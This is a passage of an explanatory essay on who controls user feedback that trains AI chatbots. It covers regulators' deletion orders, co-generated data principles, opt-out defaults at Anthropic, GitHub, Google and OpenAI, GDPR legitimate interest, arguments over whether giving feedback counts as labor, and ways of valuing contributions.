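Regulators can go further than individual users. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from data illegally collected from Facebook users. The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app, gave the company ninety days to destroy any models or algorithms developed with illegally collected user data (Mintz, 2024). The data included photos and videos from people who had deactivated their accounts. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech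 firms to kill their algorithms* explains that an algorithm is a product of its data, so a company that deleted only the data would keep much of what it had gained.

Read literally, "in whole or in part" would cover a reward model trained on even one unlawful example, and any chatbot trained on that model's scores. But Gesser, Rubin and Gressel note that the remedy arises when a company had no legal authority to use the data in the way it did. The feedback license exists to provide that authority, so a user who regrets a thumbs-down would have little basis for complaint. A complaint would be much stronger if a company promised not to train on code while Privacy Mode was on, then trained on it anyway.

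The FTC may also be losing interest in these orders. Law360 reported in spring 2026 that Commissioner Mark Meador had described deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he also said all options remained available. In Europe, the board that coordinates national privacy regulators advised in December 2024 that those regulators can order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data if milder steps aren't enough.

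### Co-generated data

So far the law has mostly given rights to whoever wrote the text, is identifiable in the data or controls the pool of data. The idea of co-generated data is based instead on who helped to produce the data. A thumbs-down exists because a user made a judgment and a company built the model, the button and the database. Perhaps both should therefore have some say over it, even if neither owns it outright.

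The *ALI/ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023) gives the fullest statement of this idea. It is a set of recommendations to courts and legislators from the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, two associations of legal experts, and has no legal force of its own. It lists four rights a contributor might have against whoever controls the data: to access it, to make the controller stop using it, to have it corrected, and to receive a share of the profits.

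The Principles rank four kinds of contribution to decide how far a party helped generate the data. Being the subject of the information counts most, followed by carrying out the activity that produced it, assembling data into something of a new quality, and finally supplying the software. This ranking favors the user when the data is a single thumbs-down. But one user's share of a pool of a million ratings is tiny, and the Principles disregard contributions that are insignificant in the circumstances. The answer may therefore depend on whether a court considers the single rating or the whole pool, which the Principles don't settle for a case like this.

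Having contributed isn't enough to establish a right. A court would also weigh the contributor's reasons, the controller's legitimate interests, any imbalance in bargaining power and the public interest. The individual rights have conditions of their own:

- **Stopping use.** The use must cause or threaten significant harm, and its purpose must also be inconsistent with the way the person came to contribute. Someone who rated a chatbot's health advice might meet both conditions if the company used the rating to raise their insurance premium. Ordinary training, disclosed in the terms, would rarely meet either.
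- **Correction.** The error must risk more than insignificant harm. A user whose friendly follow-up question went into the dataset as a complaint would probably have no claim.
- **A share of profits.** Contributors normally get none without a contract or statute that provides for it. The exception requires exceptionally high profits, a contributor who was in no position to bargain, and a contribution that was either irreplaceable or cost significant effort. A click fails the last condition. A specialist who spent days correcting a model's answers might pass it, but would still have to show that the profits came from using that data.

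Van Erp and Swinnen (2022), in *The legal status of co-generated data*, consider the Principles alongside three older property rules for dividing things that several people helped to make. Under accession, the owner of a larger thing also owns a minor part joined to it, which would favor the company. Under commingling, people whose grain ends up in one silo own the mixture in proportion to what they put in, so someone who contributed one rating to a pool of a million would own a one-millionth share. Under specification, a person who makes a new thing from someone else's materials keeps it in many legal systems but may owe compensation, which is perhaps the closest match for a reward model. But all three rules developed for physical objects, where one person's possession excludes others, and a user who gives a company a correction still has the correction.

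The EU's Data Act gives people who use connected products, such as cars and smart appliances, a right to the data they generate by using them, but it doesn't give chatbot users a general right of this kind. The Global Partnership on AI's *Co-generation of data* (2025) offers principles for legislators drafting new copyright or data protection rights in what people put into generative AI systems and what comes out.

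### The case against new property rights in data

There are good reasons for a legislature not to go further and make users the owners of their feedback, with a right to sell it and to exclude others from it. Property helps settle who may use something when one person's use prevents another's, but any number of developers can learn from the same correction. People also don't seem to need ownership as an incentive, since they already give feedback without it. A property right in the content of a correction could even do harm. If the first person to notice the missing condition in the database command owned that observation, other users might need permission to report the same mistake.

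The practical objection is more damaging. Owners can usually sell or give away what they own, and a company can make this a condition of using its product. SpaceXSI's clause on usage data already assigns to the company any ownership rights the user has. If a legislature created a new property right in clicks, that clause could transfer it to SpaceXSI at once. Users would then be no better off, and the company would have a stronger right to exclude everyone else.

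Supporters of new rights can reply that companies already keep feedback to themselves through secrecy and contracts, so refusing rights to users mostly preserves the companies' control rather than leaving feedback free for all to use. This is a fair point, but it supports giving users particular rights more than it supports ownership. A legislature could let contributors inspect their feedback, reuse it with a competing developer or stop harmful uses of it, and could make those rights impossible to sign away. The GDPR already gives people a right of access that a company can't remove through its terms.

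## Consent, defaults and what opting out achieves

The feedback license rests on users' agreement, so its fairness depends on whether people know what they are agreeing to, have a real alternative and can withdraw later. The GDPR similarly requires consent to be informed, specific, freely given, expressed by a clear action and as easy to withdraw as to give. Most of the big AI products fall short on at least one of these points, although European law lets companies train on personal data without consent in some circumstances.

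### What users can find out

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 28 documents that govern the chatbots of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. All six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The uncertainty is mainly about Amazon, whose privacy policy doesn't mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice inside its chatbot.

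A user would struggle to work this out. Researchers needed six documents to establish what OpenAI does, and nearly every company disclosed some practices only on pages linked from its main privacy policy. Companies usually email customers about big changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the linked pages. Only Anthropic's and Google's documents explicitly listed user feedback as a source of training data, though OpenAI's help pages now mention it too. The documents don't explain how a company interprets a thumbs-down or how much weight it gives one.

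Some users are also too young to give legal consent. Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, although Google did so only if teenagers opted in. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18, and OpenAI now lets parents decide for linked teen accounts.

Businesses usually get the opposite default, with no training unless they opt in. This default depends on whether the product is sold for business use. People who pay for ChatGPT Pro or GitHub Copilot Pro+ are still in the consumer tier, so King and colleagues aren't quite right to call this a two-tiered system in which paying customers have privacy that consumers must ask for. The purchasing department of a company with trade secrets would probably refuse to buy a tool that trained on them.

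### Anthropic's choice screen

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in, with exceptions such as feedback. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 28, 2025) announced that users of the Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to allow training on new chats and on old ones they resumed. If they allowed it, Anthropic would keep those chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not apply to business, government and education customers.

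Press accounts differ on the pop-up that existing users saw. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* includes a screenshot and describes a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" button, and a small training switch that was already on. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI will start training on your data soon* calls the button blue, but agrees that pressing it opted people in unless they turned off the smaller switch. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reports that Anthropic wouldn't turn on data collection automatically, yet tells readers who object to turn the switch off before they accept.

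These accounts are compatible. The switch that allowed training was already on, but it had no effect until the user pressed "Accept", so in that sense collection wasn't automatic. Anyone who pressed "Accept" without turning the switch off had agreed to training.

Ignoring Anthropic's pop-up did not count as agreement, although The Decoder's account suggests that it did. Users could put off the decision until a deadline, which Anthropic moved from September 28 to October 8, and then had to choose before they could continue using Claude. They had a real alternative, since they could refuse training and keep the product, but the screen's design made it easy to agree without noticing. The Decoder argues that this design breaks the GDPR, because the EU's Court of Justice doesn't accept a pre-ticked box as consent. That would be decisive if Anthropic relied only on consent, but *Claude.ai switches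 to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) notes that the new policy also cites "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent.

### GitHub Copilot's new default

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced a similar change for its coding assistant Copilot in March 2026 and gave users 30 days' notice. Since April 24 it has trained on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. GitHub lists what it may collect:

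- suggestions that the programmer accepted or modified
- thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings
- prompts, and the code around the cursor
- comments, file names and the way the programmer moves around a project

The first two items are user feedback in the sense used here, and the others provide the context that makes that feedback useful for training. The Business and Enterprise plans are exempt. Students and teachers who get the Pro plan free are also exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

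GitHub doesn't train on private code stored on its servers ("at rest"), but it may train on pieces of the same code that Copilot processes while someone is working on it. Each account has its own training setting, so a programmer who opts out may still have their code collected when a collaborator with training turned on opens the shared project. GitHub may also share the data with Microsoft. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the user's opt-out still applies there.

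People who had earlier refused to let GitHub collect this data for "product improvements" stayed opted out. GitHub opted in everyone else on these plans, including people who had never thought about the earlier setting. It announced the change publicly, and people who opt out keep all of Copilot's features. But it counted users who did nothing as having agreed, whereas Anthropic at least made its users press a button.

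### Ratings can override the setting

As noted earlier, one rating in ChatGPT or Claude can release the whole conversation for training even when the user has turned training off. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), a user who sends feedback with the "Keep Activity" setting off also sends up to the last 24 hours of their chats, along with any files or data from connected apps that those chats contain. Google may use all of it to develop its AI, and may keep for up to three years anything its staff review.

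The table sets out the position for consumers, using the companies' own pages from 2026 except where it gives another date.

| Product | Training on consumers' data | Effect of a rating when training is off |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Claude | User chooses at sign-up or in a pop-up | Anthropic may train on the whole conversation |
| Gemini | On while Keep Activity is on | Google may use the rating and up to 24 hours of chats |
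| GitHub Copilot | On by default | The opt-out covers ratings too |
| Microsoft Copilot (app before August 2026) | On by default, except in some countries | No separate rule given |
| Meta AI | On, with a right to object in the EU (2025) | No separate rule given |

The same gap affects Anthropic's business customers. Anthropic may train on a conversation that someone rates in its commercial products, so an employee could make a work conversation available for training with one click.

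Companies have a reasonable case for treating a rating differently from an ordinary chat, because the user has chosen to send them something and a thumbs-down is hard to interpret without the answer it refers to. That justifies collecting the answer and perhaps the question before it, but not a day of unrelated chats or an hour-long conversation in which the user mentioned an illness at the start. GitHub's policy suggests that a company can respect an opt-out and still run a feedback button. Another option is to send only the rating unless the user ticks a box to attach the conversation.

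### Alternatives and withdrawal

Opting out is a real alternative only if users don't lose much by it. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that people can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" and still keep their chat history. In Gemini, one setting, Keep Activity, controls both training and saved activity. When it is off, Google holds new chats for 72 hours, so a user who wants to look back at last month's conversations has to leave it on. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that people who used Meta AI could not opt out. EFF, a digital rights group, argues in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that users should always be able to.

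People can also switch to another company, but most leading chatbots have the same default. King and colleagues point to smaller alternatives, such as Proton, which keeps no logs of chats, and open-weight models that people can run on their own computers.

A single opt-out setting rarely covers every product or every use of a person's data. ChatGPT has separate training controls for voice and for the coding environments used with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a program for sensitive security work, even if the user has turned off the main training setting. In the older Microsoft Copilot app, opting out of training didn't stop Microsoft from using conversations for other product improvements.

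Opting out mostly affects what happens afterwards. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* describes one of the better policies. If a user turns training off, Anthropic excludes both their stored and new chats from future training runs, but the stored chats remain part of finished models and any run that has already started. GitHub promises only to stop collecting new data. If someone used Copilot for six months before opting out, GitHub may therefore still hold six months of their accepted and modified suggestions, unless they also ask for deletion. Microsoft's pages for its older app contradict each other. In its privacy FAQ, Microsoft promises to exclude "past, present, and future conversations", but in its instructions for changing the setting, it promises to exclude only future ones.

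Users can therefore withdraw, but they cannot take back everything they have already given, so the initial default matters more than it would if they could.

### How many people opt out

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and GitHub don't give opt-out rates on the pages that explain these settings. Anthropic's would be especially useful because the company has run Claude under both defaults and could compare the share of users who agreed before and after the change.

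Studies of other choices suggest that defaults have a large effect. In a 2003 online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 42% of people agreed to be organ donors when the default was not to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. Online advertising is a closer comparison. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that only 0.23% of ads shown in the United States went to people who had used the industry's system to opt out of targeting, even though many people say in surveys that they dislike targeting.

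Many of the people who didn't opt out had probably never heard of the option, and it took some effort to use, so that 0.23% doesn't mean everybody else approved. When Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission for tracking in 2021, most users refused, according to estimates from the analytics firm Flurry. That is nearly the opposite of the result under the advertising system, which assumed agreement on a similar question instead of asking for it.

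Chatbot users may care more about opting out than people who see ads, because their conversations are more personal, or they may care less, because they benefit from better models. There are no published opt-out rates to show which is true. Many of the people whose chats train these models have probably never decided whether to allow it.

### Training without consent under EU law

The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of six. Another is legitimate interest, which involves three tests. The company must have a lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not override that interest. The last test depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. In its December 2024 advice, the European Data Protection Board accepted that training AI models can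 pass these tests, depending on the facts.

Companies can keep training on by default in Europe, even though a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent, by relying on legitimate interest instead. King and colleagues found that every company that mentioned the GDPR in its policies claimed legitimate interest. In its 2026 change, GitHub added AI development to its list of legitimate interests for European and British users. Google relies on the same basis to train on chats and feedback, but it asks for consent before using audio and recordings from Gemini Live to improve its services, so it evidently can build an opt-in system for training data.

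When a company uses people's data on the basis of legitimate interest, they have a right to object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. In practice, people often object by using the opt-out switch. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would start training on Europeans' public posts and Meta AI conversations from May 27, 2025 unless they opted out. A consumer group tried to stop the use of public posts, but an appeals court in Cologne refused in a preliminary ruling that accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis. Companies have a harder time justifying the use of private conversations, because people don't expect strangers to read them.

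European regulators rejected legitimate interest as a legal basis for Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from people's photos without asking them. Legitimate interest also isn't enough for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexuality, which needs explicit consent or another specific exception. People tell chatbots a lot about their health, so a company that trains on chats must filter those details out very reliably or find an exception that applies.

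The European Commission proposed to make this easier in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Three of its changes to the GDPR would affect feedback:

- **Legitimate interest.** The law would state that companies may rely on it to develop and operate AI, subject to the same balancing of interests. People would gain an unconditional right to object.
- **Sensitive data.** A new exception would cover sensitive details that remain in training data despite a company's efforts to keep them out.
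- **Personal data.** Information would not count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. Companies could then argue that ratings they have unlinked from accounts fall outside the GDPR.

The first change would mostly confirm what regulators already accept, and the unconditional right to object would help users. The third is more worrying, because people can't object to the use of data that the law no longer treats as theirs. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject it. None of these changes can take effect until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agree on a text.

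### The case for training by default

Developers argue that everyone benefits when most people contribute. GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft's own employees raised the rate at which programmers accepted suggestions in several programming languages, though it gives no figures. It expects data from a wider range of programmers to help with a wider range of work. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) makes a similar argument about European languages and cultures. Someone who opts out still gets the improved model, so under an opt-in system people might free-ride, holding back their data while hoping that others share theirs.

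This argument has some force, because a product with few users might struggle to collect enough data from volunteers, and volunteers might differ from everyone else. As described earlier, Peng and colleagues found that a reward model was better when the same number of reactions came from more people.

Quantity is a weak argument for the largest companies to train on user data by default. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, so if only 1% had opted in, OpenAI would have had data from seven million people. Representativeness is a better argument, but developers already tolerate large gaps. They leave out most business users, and Microsoft excluded users in Brazil, China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam from training even as it argued that diverse conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures. The default also does little to broaden explicit feedback,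 because only a few percent of users rate answers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can use those ratings whatever training setting the user chooses. It mainly increases the supply of ordinary conversations and implicit feedback, which people are least likely to realize they are giving.

King and colleagues recommend requiring developers to ask users to opt in. They also criticize the label "Improve the model for everyone" for making people feel guilty about refusing. A milder option is to make everyone choose, with neither answer selected in advance. When Johnson and Goldstein tested this for organ donation, 79% of people agreed to be donors, almost as many as when consent was the default. The agreement rate for data sharing might be much lower, as it was for Apple's prompt. Anthropic was already interrupting every existing user to ask for a decision, so by leaving the switch unset it would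 have lost only the agreement of people who would have said no or hadn't noticed the question.

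## Whether giving feedback is labor

Users who knowingly agree to share their feedback still get no money for it and have little say over how the company later uses it. Supporters of "data as labor" think this is unfair and that people who produce useful data deserve some of what workers get, such as pay or the right to bargain as a group.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made an early version of this case in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), proposing that internet companies pay users for social media posts and other contributions to online culture. He and four co-authors later developed the idea in economic terms in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018). They object that companies treat user data as capital the companies created by observing willing people. They argue that this overlooks users' part in creating the data, weakens their incentive to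 contribute and distributes the gains unequally.

In a commentary with the same title, Lanier, Weyl and their co-authors blame monopsony, where a market has so few buyers that they can hold the price down. The price of user data is usually zero, partly for historical reasons outlined in Garcìa Veiga's (2020) summary of the paper. In early internet culture, people expected information to be free, so companies made their money from targeted advertising. People got used to exchanging data for free services, and kept doing so even as AI made the data more valuable.

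Also in 2018, the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, one of Lanier's co-authors, published *Radical Markets*. They compared data work to "women's work" and to African Americans' contributions to culture, both of which society had also taken for granted.

All of these writers were thinking of social media and voice assistants, and their examples include tagging a friend in a photo and asking Alexa to skip a song. Chatbot feedback suits their argument better, because a user who corrects an answer is telling the company how its product should behave. The writers also hoped data work would provide income and meaning for people who lose their jobs to automation. Newport, in *A Diamond in the Economic Rough*, liked the discussion but wasn't fully convinced, because nobody had shown that a large class of data workers was feasible.

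### By-product, commodity, capital or labor

What users can reasonably expect in return depends partly on what kind of thing feedback is. There are four main views:

| Feedback as | What this means | What users could expect |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | Users leave it behind while doing something else | Nothing beyond the product |
| Commodity | It is a good like oil, with no special tie to any person | The market price, if they own it |
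| Capital | Users invest it in the company | A financial stake |
| Labor | Users do something useful for the company | Fair terms, and perhaps pay |

Companies tend to prefer the by-product view. According to *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022), they regard data as property that they create by providing services to willing users. The view is plausible for much implicit feedback. A programmer who presses Tab wants the suggested code, and the record of the keypress is incidental. It is less plausible for a correction in a feedback box, which the user wrote for the company to read.

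In *Is Data Labor?*, Jonker (2024) objects to the commodity view because user data is always about someone's behavior. The comparison with oil is also misleading because companies design the buttons and menus that shape the data, rather than finding it already formed.

Writers use the label "capital" in two opposite ways. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use it for the view they reject, in which data belongs to the companies that collect it. Others, including the business ethicist Tae Wan Kim and colleagues in 2021, use it to mean that users are investors who deserve a return. Jonker thinks data may have features of both capital and labor, but that users' most basic problem is weak bargaining power, which they share with workers.

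### Work in the everyday sense

Jonker separates the question of whether contributing data is work in the everyday sense from whether the law should regulate it like work. In the everyday sense, work is necessary and takes effort, so people give it priority over other activities.

Jonker illustrates this with two video-game players. Joti, an investment analyst, is playing *Call of Duty* to relax when her spouse calls her to dinner. If she says she is busy, her spouse can fairly reply that she's only playing a game. Johan plays the game professionally and is practicing the same maneuver. Johan's spouse can complain about work at dinner time, but can't dismiss what Johan is doing as just playing. The players' actions are identical, but only Johan's have the priority people give to work. People also tend to think work deserves pay and recognition.

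Most data contributions do badly by this standard. Jonker imagines a professor who types keywords into a search engine while researching a paper. The professor works for a university, but the search also gives the search company training data. Few people would say the professor is working for the search company too, because producing the data took no special skill or effort and one search adds almost nothing to the algorithm. But Jonker accepts that people paid to train models with human feedback are doing labor.

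A paid annotator and an ordinary chatbot user might both press thumbs-down on the same answer, but only the annotator does it as a job. Still, the user's rating differs from a search, because people who search need the results, whereas a rating usually does nothing for the task at hand. It is a small favor to the company or to other users.

Jonker argues that the everyday idea of work explains why many people find data as labor implausible, but doesn't settle how the law should treat users. People formed that idea around industrial jobs, and it long excluded housework and childcare. *Data Leverage* (2020) draws on feminist scholars who argue that people undervalue the work behind data because, like housework, it is out of sight. Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, argues that users' contributions aren't labor because companies don't pay for them. But raising children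 is work, even though nobody pays parents to do it.

### The argument from bargaining power

A different argument for protecting users doesn't need feedback to be work in the everyday sense:

1. Users' actions create value for a company.
2. Users bargain with that company from a position like that of workers.
3. People in that position deserve similar protections.
4. So users deserve similar protections.

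Users' reactions clearly have some value, since companies such as Cursor have used them to improve their products. But people disagree about where the value comes from. *Big data, bigger dilemmas* (2015) describes an older dispute about social media, in which Christian Fuchs traced the value to users' free labor, while Adam Arvidsson and Elanor Colleoni traced it to companies' ability to attract people's feelings and good opinion. A post on the blog of the journal *Big Data & Society* (2025) takes the stricter Marxist view that data a company has merely extracted and stored has no value until further labor transforms it. By that reasoning, the value of a million thumbs-downs would come from the work of the staff who filter them and train a model on them.

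Jonker makes the good point in reply that factory workers also depend on tools and a layout someone else provided, and they are still working. Users and staff can both contribute to the value of a reward model. However, creating value for someone doesn't by itself put them in your debt. A family that restores a run-down house may raise the price of every home on the street, but the neighbors owe it nothing. The argument therefore depends mostly on bargaining.

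Jonker finds three reasons why workers usually bargain from a weak position, and a parallel to each among internet users. The parallels are uneven for people who use chatbots:

| Source of weakness | Workers | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Need to take part | Most need a regular income | They can refuse to rate answers, but any use produces behavior |
| Easy to replace | A company can usually manage without one worker | A company loses almost nothing when one user leaves |
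| Open-ended terms | Employers decide on tasks as needs change | Companies decide on new uses of data later |

Most people need a wage because they have too little wealth to live on. Jonker draws a parallel with internet users, nearly all of whom expose data because search, shopping and social networks run on it. The parallel is unconvincing for ratings, since anyone can use ChatGPT for years without rating a response, and most users rarely rate one. It is more convincing for implicit feedback, although most of the big products let users keep that out of training. Employees whose jobs require them to use an AI tool have the least choice.

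Users are even easier to replace than workers, because one person's data makes almost no difference to a model trained on millions of examples. Jonker adds that people find it hard to leave a social network when their friends are on it. Chatbot users don't face this obstacle. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude may lose saved chats and memories, but can do the same tasks without persuading anyone else to move.

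Customers can also be easy to replace without getting bad terms. Losing one shopper matters little to a supermarket, but it keeps prices down because many shoppers would notice an increase and go elsewhere. Competition does less to improve feedback terms, since few users read them and most leading chatbots train on chats by default. Jonker doubts that better information would solve this, because users who understand the terms still can't negotiate them. European cookie notices, for instance, have mostly frustrated people without changing what they accept. Business customers have more bargaining power and usually get a better default, which supports Jonker's view.

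Giving feedback most closely resembles employment in its open-ended terms. An employment contract can't list every task, so the employer has discretion that it may abuse. Feedback licenses give companies even more discretion. Jonker points out that companies keep data partly because it may be useful for another purpose later. For example, Facebook data collected for academic research was later used to profile potential swing voters for the Trump campaign.

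A company that holds users' feedback has discretion over data, not over how users spend their day, as an employer has with its workers. This limits which labor protections should extend to users. Some labor laws, such as limits on hours and workplace safety rules, exist because employers direct the people they hire. Users don't need a similar legal limit on how much feedback they give. Laws that strengthen workers' bargaining position by letting them organize and strike are more relevant to users.

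Even these protections don't follow automatically from weak bargaining power. Tenants and borrowers also face terms they can't negotiate, and the law usually protects them without treating them as workers. A person who loses a job also loses much more than one who stops using a chatbot. One could consistently accept Jonker's account of users' weak position and conclude that they need stronger consumer protection. Jonker concludes that the comparison with labor makes data unions and data strikes worth investigating, but that the choice of policy depends on how well each would work and whether it is politically feasible.

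### Horses, workers and fair terms

In *Are We Horses?* (2026), Kim and Nicholas Vincent ask whether users are like horses that leave manure behind or like workers whose efforts help create value. The title alludes to a comparison economists make between workers who lose their jobs to AI and horses that lost theirs to cars. Kim and Vincent suggest that scrolling, clicking and solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots can be a "thin form of labor" for companies that rely on data.

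If this labor is called "thin", a click can count as a contribution without being a job, much as cooking dinner at home produces something useful without earning a wage. Kim and Vincent draw on debates about this kind of household production. But the comparison suggests that thin labor gives people only modest claims, because running a household takes many hours a week, while rating a chatbot's answers takes most users a few seconds at a time.

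Kim and Vincent think the key issue is whether companies use data on fair terms, and that ownership matters less. They connect this to unconscionable contracts, which are so one-sided that courts may refuse to enforce them. Their emphasis on terms makes sense for feedback, since a company could require users to sign away any ownership right. A user doesn't need to own a rating to object that one click gives the company the whole conversation. A court or regulator could ask whether that term is reasonable, whether users could have expected it, and whether the company could have collected less.

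Miller presents the work more boldly in *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*, an article for Carnegie Mellon University, where Kim teaches. Miller writes that the research calls for a "radical rethink of fairness and compensation" and quotes Kim as saying that users may be "essential workers". Kim and Vincent's abstract is more restrained. They expect users to gain only "modest forms of bargaining power" from data unions, data strikes and rights to move or erase data, and say they are not offering a final theory. The abstract is easier to defend, because any one user's feedback, a thin form of labor, is hardly essential work.

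### A click, a lawyer's draft and a correction at work

Under these accounts, whether feedback is labor depends on the kind of feedback. Jonker borrows useful distinctions from *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023), including whether people know a company is capturing their data, whether they produce it as part of their job, and whether they are uniquely placed to provide it.

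| Feedback | Work in the everyday sense? | Weak bargaining position? | Thin labor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-click rating | No | Partly, but the user can easily refuse | Yes, barely |
| A lawyer's rewrite of a draft | Yes, for the client | Partly, but the lawyer's skill is scarcer | Yes, and less thin |
| An employee's correction of an AI tool | Yes, for the employer | Yes, mainly toward the employer | Yes, but the employer already pays for the time |

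A user who presses thumbs-down on a recipe knows that the company will receive the rating, but may not know that it also receives the conversation. The user isn't doing a job, and millions of others could have given the same rating. The user's strongest complaint is about the terms, such as how much of the conversation the company keeps.

A harder case is a lawyer who asks a chatbot to draft a contract, spends an hour rewriting it, and pastes the final version back into the chat to ask for a summary. The rewriting is skilled work that could be valuable training data, and an AI company might pay an expert annotator for something very similar. But the lawyer did it for a paying client. Jonker separates the data contribution from any work that surrounds it, which here leaves only the few seconds it took to paste the text. If the lawyer instead spends ten minutes explaining in the feedback box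 why a clause was unenforceable, that is work for the AI company, or at least a gift to it.

The lawyer could object that the company gets an hour of expertise whatever the lawyer's reasons were. This is a reasonable argument for sharing the gains, but it depends on the value of what the company received, not on whom the lawyer was working for, so it is closer to treating feedback as capital or a commodity than as labor. The lawyer can also sell the same expertise elsewhere, which most people who rate recipes can't do.

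The employee's correction is plainly work, and the employer pays for it. The employee usually has no contract with the AI company, so the employer chooses the tool and decides whether to share data. Employees have a serious interest in what happens to their corrections if those corrections help a tool take over some of their tasks. They would naturally bargain over this with their employer, and in many countries they can already join a union and negotiate over new technology.

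### Whether a better product is payment enough

Many people would say that companies already repay users with a free or improved product. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) provides an economic basis for this view. In its model, a company that serves more customers collects more data, which helps it predict what will work and offer a better product. Each sale brings in both money and data, so the company is willing to charge less. Suppose it costs $10 a month to provide an app and each user's data is worth $4 to the company. Competing companies would charge about $6, and users would in effect have received $4 for their data. If the data were worth $10 or more, the app could be free.

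Farboodi and Veldkamp call this barter, and they estimate that counting it would have raised US GDP by 3–6% a year from 2003 to 2018. Their figure covers the whole economy, of which feedback on AI products was then a tiny part. They also show that the resulting amount of data is efficient in the long run, as long as one company's use of data doesn't harm others. On this account, separate payments for data are unnecessary because prices already reflect its value.

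The result depends on competition. If there are only a few buyers of data, as Lanier and Weyl maintain, a company could offer users less than their data is worth. The result also depends on how companies use the data. When companies in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model could use data to take customers from one another, they collected more than was good for society. In the extreme case, their gains canceled out completely.

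Even when the outcome is efficient, the model doesn't show that users get a fair share. To assess welfare, Farboodi and Veldkamp assume that all households are identical and that company profits go to them. The people who supply the data therefore also profit from it, so how the gains are split between users and shareholders makes no difference in the model. In reality the split matters a lot, because most people who rate a chatbot's answers don't own a meaningful stake in the company.

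The benefit also depends little on what each person contributes. A GitHub Copilot Pro subscriber who shares data gets the same product at the same price as one who opts out. Subscriptions might cost more if companies couldn't train on user data, but everyone would pay the increase. A better product is therefore a real return to users as a whole. It is probably a fair exchange for someone who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down twice a year, but it is much less convincing as compensation for someone who writes detailed corrections every day.

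Finally, barter is hard to judge when people can't see the price. According to an article from Columbia Business School, every purchase is also a sale of data, and customers often don't notice the sale. A company that wanted to rely on the barter argument could offer two prices, with and without training on users' data, to show users what it thought their data was worth.

### Whether feedback takes too little effort to count

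Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button takes about a second, so it is hard to see as work. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Li and colleagues describe people around the world as having "uncompensated side gigs" generating content for AI models. That description is fair for someone who regularly writes long answers on a public forum, but exaggerated for someone who occasionally rates a recipe.

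Jonker replies that many recognized jobs don't require much effort in the ordinary sense. Artists' models and research subjects earn money partly for traits they did nothing to acquire, and a celebrity may earn a fee for turning up at a party. These examples show that easy work can still be work. But the celebrity gives up an evening and the model holds a pose for hours, which is more than someone gives up by clicking once. The objection also doesn't apply to written corrections, which can take real time and skill.

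A better reply is that small efforts add up. If a rating takes two seconds, a million ratings take about 556 hours, or nearly fourteen weeks of full-time work. A company that hired annotators to do the same work would expect to pay them for all of it. But each user has given only two seconds, so it would be strange for any one of them to demand wages. If the company owes something for this work, it owes it to the contributors as a group.

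## What contributors could be paid

How much a company should pay for feedback, and whom it should pay, depends on why it pays. It might pay because people deserve something for their effort or contribution, because payment brings in useful feedback it wouldn't otherwise get, or because the people who helped produce a profit should get a fair share of it. Lanier and Weyl use all three reasons to argue for treating data as labor.

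None of these reasons requires feedback to be labor in the full sense, but they often support different sums and different recipients. A volunteer who has already sent in a hundred careful corrections has a strong claim based on desert but none based on incentive, because they did the work without pay.

### Three reports of one fault

Suppose three users each notice the same fault in a chatbot, and any of them can report it. One report is enough for the company to fix the fault, and the fix is worth $90. There are at least three ways to value the reports:

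- **Given the other two.** If the company already has two reports, a third adds nothing. This is true of each report in turn, so each is worth $0.
- **Averaged over all orders of arrival.** The reports can arrive in six orders. Each user comes first in two of them, adding $90, and adds nothing in the other four. The average is (2 × $90) ÷ 6 = $30. This is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953.
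- **All together.** If none of the three reports the fault, the company loses the whole $90, so that is what they can jointly withhold.

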